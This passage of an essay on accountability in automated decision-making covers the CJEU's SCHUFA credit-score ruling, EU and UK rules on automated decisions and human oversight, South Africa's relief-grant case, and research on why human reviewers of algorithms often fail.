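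The judges had to settle whether a score was a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example and adds that a decision "may include a measure". The CJEU read the term as broad enough to cover calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. To assess the score's effect on OQ, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost every case where a consumer's score is too low. The score therefore played "a determining role", and the judges concluded that producing it was the decision.

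They also explained what would have gone wrong if only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. OQ could have demanded this from the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. The agency does know, but it would not have had to tell her, because it would not have made the decision. In Bovens's terms, the duty to explain would have fallen on a body that generally couldn't. A bank that had an employee approve each refusal might also have argued that nobody had made an automated decision.

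The CJEU read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless an exception covers it. Germany has a statute on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that it qualified as an exception, because it regulates how companies use scores and not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden judges.

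### How strong is "strongly"?

The ruling makes the agency's duties depend on how its customers use its scores. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below its cut-off, while another asks for payslips, talks to the applicants and refuses 60. SCHUFA performs the same calculation for both, but under the ruling it has made a decision about the first bank's applicants and perhaps not about the second's. An agency may not know how each bank uses its scores, and the judges did not say what share of refusals would be enough to make a score count as a decision.

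The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of reliance on the score. A bank whose staff examine every file carefully might still refuse 98 out of 100 applicants, if the score was right about those 98. To find out whether staff weigh anything besides the score, a regulator would have to compare similar applicants just above and just below the cut-off, as Albright did with risk labels in Kentucky.

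Still, a test based on what lenders do is better than one based on what the contract between agency and bank calls the score. If the contract's wording settled the matter, any supplier could avoid Article 22 by labelling its output "for information only". The CJEU's test also does not cover genuine advice. Even if European privacy law applied in Wisconsin, the pretrial recommendation in Dane County would probably not count as a decision, because the judge often departed from it.

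A weakness of the ruling is that it concentrates on the score, though the bank's cut-off matters just as much. If the bank in the example accepted anyone above 85 per cent, the applicant at 90 would get the loan. The bank's refusal may be an automated decision too, in which case the applicant can ask the bank about the cut-off and the agency about the score, but only if they know to ask both.

### What an explanation must contain

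In February 2025 the court ruled on what such an applicant should be told. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was nevertheless good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court had already found that the agency broke the law by not explaining the assessment properly. The court that had to enforce this finding did not know what to require of the agency, so it asked the CJEU.

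According to the CJEU's summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because hardly anyone could follow it. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

Suppose the operator requires 60 points and the customer has 55 because she lost eight for moving house recently. The agency could tell her that she would have had 63 points, and the contract, if she had not moved. Sarah Meredith learned something similar about her age from the liver calculator. The customer can now check whether the agency has the right date for her move, but she still does not know why moving should lower her score by eight points or why the operator requires 60. The agency can also choose which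 change to mention, and a true statement about her address might distract from a more questionable item in the formula.

The court ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Countries cannot exempt trade secrets as a general rule. SCHUFA could therefore no longer end the matter by refusing to give OQ the weights. This improves accountability because a body with the power to act can examine the formula even if the public never does, though it is less useful to a customer who needs a phone soon, since the review would take time.

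### Proposed changes to European law

Article 22 was still in force unchanged at the beginning of December 2026, but the EU is considering amendments as part of the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a package to cut companies' compliance costs, with a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029.

The dispute over Article 22 is mostly about the exception for automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. If a bank employs people who could assess a loan application, it is hard to argue that automating the assessment is necessary. The Commission wanted to make clear that automation can be necessary even when a human could take the same decision. The digital rights network EDRi warned in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that this would make automated decisions easier to justify. The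 EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), asked for clearer drafting. They also wanted to keep the ban in principle that the CJEU had recognised, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, first dropped the change. But its June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), repeats the Commission's point about contracts in an explanatory passage. The passage adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks between the institutions cannot start until the Parliament has a position too, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital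 Omnibus*. In December the Swedish business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that work in the Parliament had paused because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided.

If the contract exception widened, a bank could automate refusals more freely but would still have to provide a human on request. Applicants who know about that right and have time to use it would lose little. The ban also protects other applicants, because it applies without a request.

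### The duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, which it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

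These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, negotiators agreed on 6 May to change parts of the Act, including the timetable, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed the compromise a week later. The compromise, which the Council was due to approve on 29 June, moves the date for uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Europeans therefore have a court ruling about who decides, but the AI Act does not yet require anyone to oversee the software well.

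Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version. Companies may now make significant decisions automatically in most circumstances, as long as they tell people, let them comment on and contest the result, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling determined the outcome. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

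The British test makes it harder to disguise an automatic refusal by having an employee click "confirm". But it focuses on the lender's staff, whereas the CJEU looked at the agency that produced the score. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it, so someone in OQ's position in Britain could have more trouble getting an answer from the agency.

Under both systems, the special rights to contest a decision apply only if it was solely automated. An applicant whose file an employee reads for five minutes may therefore have fewer of these rights than one whom a computer rejects without human review, even if the employee added very little to the decision.

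### South Africa's relief grant

In a South African case, judges reviewed an automated system without first asking whether a human was involved. The Social Relief of Distress grant, which began during the pandemic, pays a few hundred rand a month to adults with almost no income. People apply online, and software compares their details with government databases and checks with their banks how much money entered their accounts. Anyone who received more than 624 rand in a month could lose the grant for that month, even if the money was a loan from a relative or was being passed on to someone else. Applicants could not submit new evidence on appeal.

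The Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants sued, and in January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour. The court found it unlawful to accept only online applications, to count any money received as income, and to bar new evidence on appeal. The government sought to appeal.

The system had a fixed rule and no official weighing individual cases, but a court could examine its threshold and definition of income, which were set out in published regulations that a minister had to defend. SCHUFA gave its score to lenders who were free to ignore it, yet OQ could not find out what had counted against her.

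### When the overseer cannot oversee

European and British law both rely on the idea that decisions become more accountable when a person has the last word. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that most assume people can spot an algorithm's errors, though the research suggests they often can't. The policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed system look acceptable. If the system fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

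The trial results on bail support Green's doubts about people's ability to correct a score, though some judges did it well. When mistakes are rare, a reviewer can also overturn more sound decisions than wrong ones. Suppose software refuses 1,000 applications and 50 of the refusals are wrong. A reviewer who sees little besides the score might catch half of the wrong refusals but also overturn 5 per cent of the sound ones. The reviewer would then reverse 25 wrong refusals and about 48 sound ones.

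Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes what can happen to such a reviewer. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, so pilots with little practice in flying by hand at that height suddenly had to do so with confusing instruments. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors.

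In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators believed a valve had closed because a light on the panel had gone out. The light going out meant only that the control system had sent the command to close, and the valve was stuck open. The operators made serious mistakes, but they were also relying on a badly designed report. A loan officer is in much the same position when they see "high risk" and don't know that the label comes from somebody else's unpaid bill.

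Defenders of oversight reply that bad oversight causes these failures. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight can work if overseers have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions and the right intentions. In practice, overseers need time and the authority to refuse.

Some evidence for this comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score when deciding which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff did not know about the fault, but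 they had details from the callers and could look up the family's records.

Information of that kind would change the results for the 1,000 refusals. A reviewer with payslips and time to telephone applicants might catch 40 of the 50 mistakes and wrongly overturn only about ten sound refusals, or 1 per cent. But at 20 minutes a file the work would take 333 hours, compared with 67 hours at four minutes, and an agency that bought the software to save on staff may not want to pay for this. Green seems right that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm is suitable and the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to examine the evidence. To test the oversight, an agency could mix some deliberately wrong scores into a trial and count how many its staff catch.

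### Three people who might answer

Even a well-equipped reviewer can answer for only part of a decision. It helps to separate whoever sets the objective, whoever builds the report and whoever signs. In a bank that uses an agency's score, they might be:

| Role | Who it is | What they can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the objective | The managers who choose the cut-off | Why a 10 per cent risk of default is too high |
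| Builds the report | The credit agency | Which facts lowered the score, and by how much |
| Signs | The loan officer | Why this applicant did or did not deserve an exception |

Elish's pilots and operators had to answer for the work of people in the other two roles. The SCHUFA ruling corrects this by making whoever builds the report answerable for it. It does less to hold managers responsible for the cut-off they set, which affects every applicant even though the managers may never see one.

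Dividing responsibility creates a danger similar to the one Jensen saw in giving managers several goals. The officer can blame the score, the agency can blame the cut-off, and the managers can say the officer was free to make an exception. An applicant should not have to work out which of them is right. The organisation that gives the applicant the result could be required to take the complaint and get answers from the others, and its contract with the agency could require the agency to supply them. Under such a rule, the bank in OQ's case could not have replied that it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

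The officer's share of the blame should depend on what the officer could have done. An officer who had the payslips, enough time and permission to approve the loan, but refused it without reading them, should bear much of the blame. If the bank expects 120 files a day and questions every exception, the managers who set those terms should answer for the mistakes that get through.
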